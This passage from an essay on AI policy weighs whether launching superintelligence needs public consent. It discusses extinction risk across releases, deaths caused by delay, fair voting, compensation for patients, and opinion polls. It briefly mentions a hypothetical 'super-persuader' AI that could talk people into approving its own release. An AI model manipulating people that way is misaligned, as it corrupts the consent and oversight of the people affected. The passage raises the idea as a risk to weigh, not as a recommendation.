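Voters would also need to know what they were agreeing to, because consent to one release isn't consent to all of them. Häggström warns against treating each new model as a separate risk. Even if a 2% risk of extinction were acceptable for one release, taking it again with each new model would make extinction more likely than not after 35 releases.

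The timing of the vote could also matter. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Once such a system exists, people's agreement no longer shows that a deal is fair, and they might need AI advisers of their own before their consent counted. That is a reason to hold the vote before the AI in question can argue for its own approval.

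### Deaths that nobody chose

The most obvious reply to Häggström is that people don't consent to the present situation either. The people who die every day of ordinary causes never voted to delay superintelligence. If imposing death without consent is wrong, a law that postpones a cure seems to need consent as much as launching superintelligence does.

A law delaying superintelligence would stop people from trying to save lives, like a police officer who prevents a surgeon from operating. That is more than failing to save someone, so the moral difference many people see between killing and failing to save does less to justify the law than it seems to. Still, the officer may be right to intervene if the operation could blow up the hospital, because patients' strong claim to a treatment that endangers only themselves becomes much weaker when the treatment endangers everybody else.

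Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that we put others at risk whenever we drive to work or talk to someone while carrying flu. Risking other people's deaths therefore can't be wrong in itself, and whether it is acceptable has to depend on the numbers. Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to need permission, since even crossing a street could in theory start a chain of events that ends in a global disaster.

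A 10% risk of extinction is 700 times the yearly risk of dying on the road, though. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or roughly one person in 7,000. Drivers also impose similar risks on one another, and nearly everyone benefits from roads. A few companies that endanger 8 billion people aren't in that position, even if they mean to share the benefits. Decker's argument shows that some level of risk must be acceptable, but not who should set it.

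Requiring unanimous consent would rule out both launching a superintelligence and delaying it. If each of 8 billion people had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing a proposal, about 8,000 would refuse it. Since either a launch or a delay has to happen, people can't demand consent for every option, only a fair way of choosing between them.

A fair way of deciding has to account for people's different interests. The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, but they are a minority, so a vote could sacrifice them to the young and healthy, just as it could sacrifice the valley. Bostrom points out that the poor also tend to have fewer years left than the rich, even after allowing for the younger populations of poor countries. This gives many poor people a further reason to prefer an early launch.

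A grandmother may prefer a later launch of superintelligence for her grandchild's sake, so it is safer to ask old and sick people what they want than to infer it from their life expectancy.

If the majority chooses delay, the argument for compensation applies to patients too, because delay would harm them to make other people safer. A society that accepted this argument could pay for research on the diseases most likely to kill them during the wait, and give them earlier access to experimental drugs. Neither requires ASI, and both would help people who would die too soon to benefit from later wealth.

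### What the public says

Polls are a poor substitute for the informed vote that Häggström wants, but they give some idea of how it might go. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

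The 64% includes both people who would accept ASI once it was proven safe and people who would never accept it, so it isn't evidence that most Americans want a permanent ban. "Proven safe" is also a high standard, and someone could choose that answer without deciding whether a 1% risk would be low enough.

YouGov polled 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, another campaign group, and found that 60% favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI. A milder law, which would make developers prove their systems safe before release, had 87% support. The difference suggests that many people object to the danger more than to the technology.

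In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first even if that means fewer rules. Respondents chose the rules by 80% to 9%. However, the question was about AI in general, and data security is a much more familiar worry than extinction.

None of these figures measures how people would weigh a year's delay against a cure for a disease they already have. The United States and Britain also have only about 5% of the world's population. A poll closer to Häggström's requirement would cover many more countries, describe both the risk and the promised benefit to respondents, and report the answers of the old and the seriously ill separately.
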